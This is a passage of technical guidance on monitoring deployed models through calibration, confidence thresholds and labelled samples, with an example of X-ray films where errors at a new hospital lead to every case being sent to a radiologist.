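The main quantities to monitor are the error rate and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, both measured on a regular random sample. Between samples, the operator can watch mean confidence and the share of cases above the threshold. A marked change in either is a good reason to label more cases early, but steady values don't show that the model is still accurate.

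The operator should recheck the confidence threshold at every new site and after every recalibration. Afrin and Shihab kept a threshold of 0.5 while correcting the judges' scores with Platt scaling fitted on other domains. The share of answers above the threshold fell from 74% to 37%, and their measure of decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. If a correction turns 0.9 into 0.8 and keeps the cases in the same order, moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 accepts the same cases. But checking whether those cases are still safe to accept requires labeled examples from above the threshold.

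Recalibration can't fix a model that assigns higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers. In the earlier example of technicians' marks on X-ray films, the model was wrong on 50% of the films above the threshold at the new hospital and on 25% of those below it. Labelling 50 films from each group would reveal about 25 mistakes in the first and 12 or 13 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The operator should then stop using confidence to decide which cases the model handles alone, and send every case to a radiologist until the developer has retrained the model. The operator should do the same if the ranking still works but no threshold gives an acceptable error rate on a useful share of cases.
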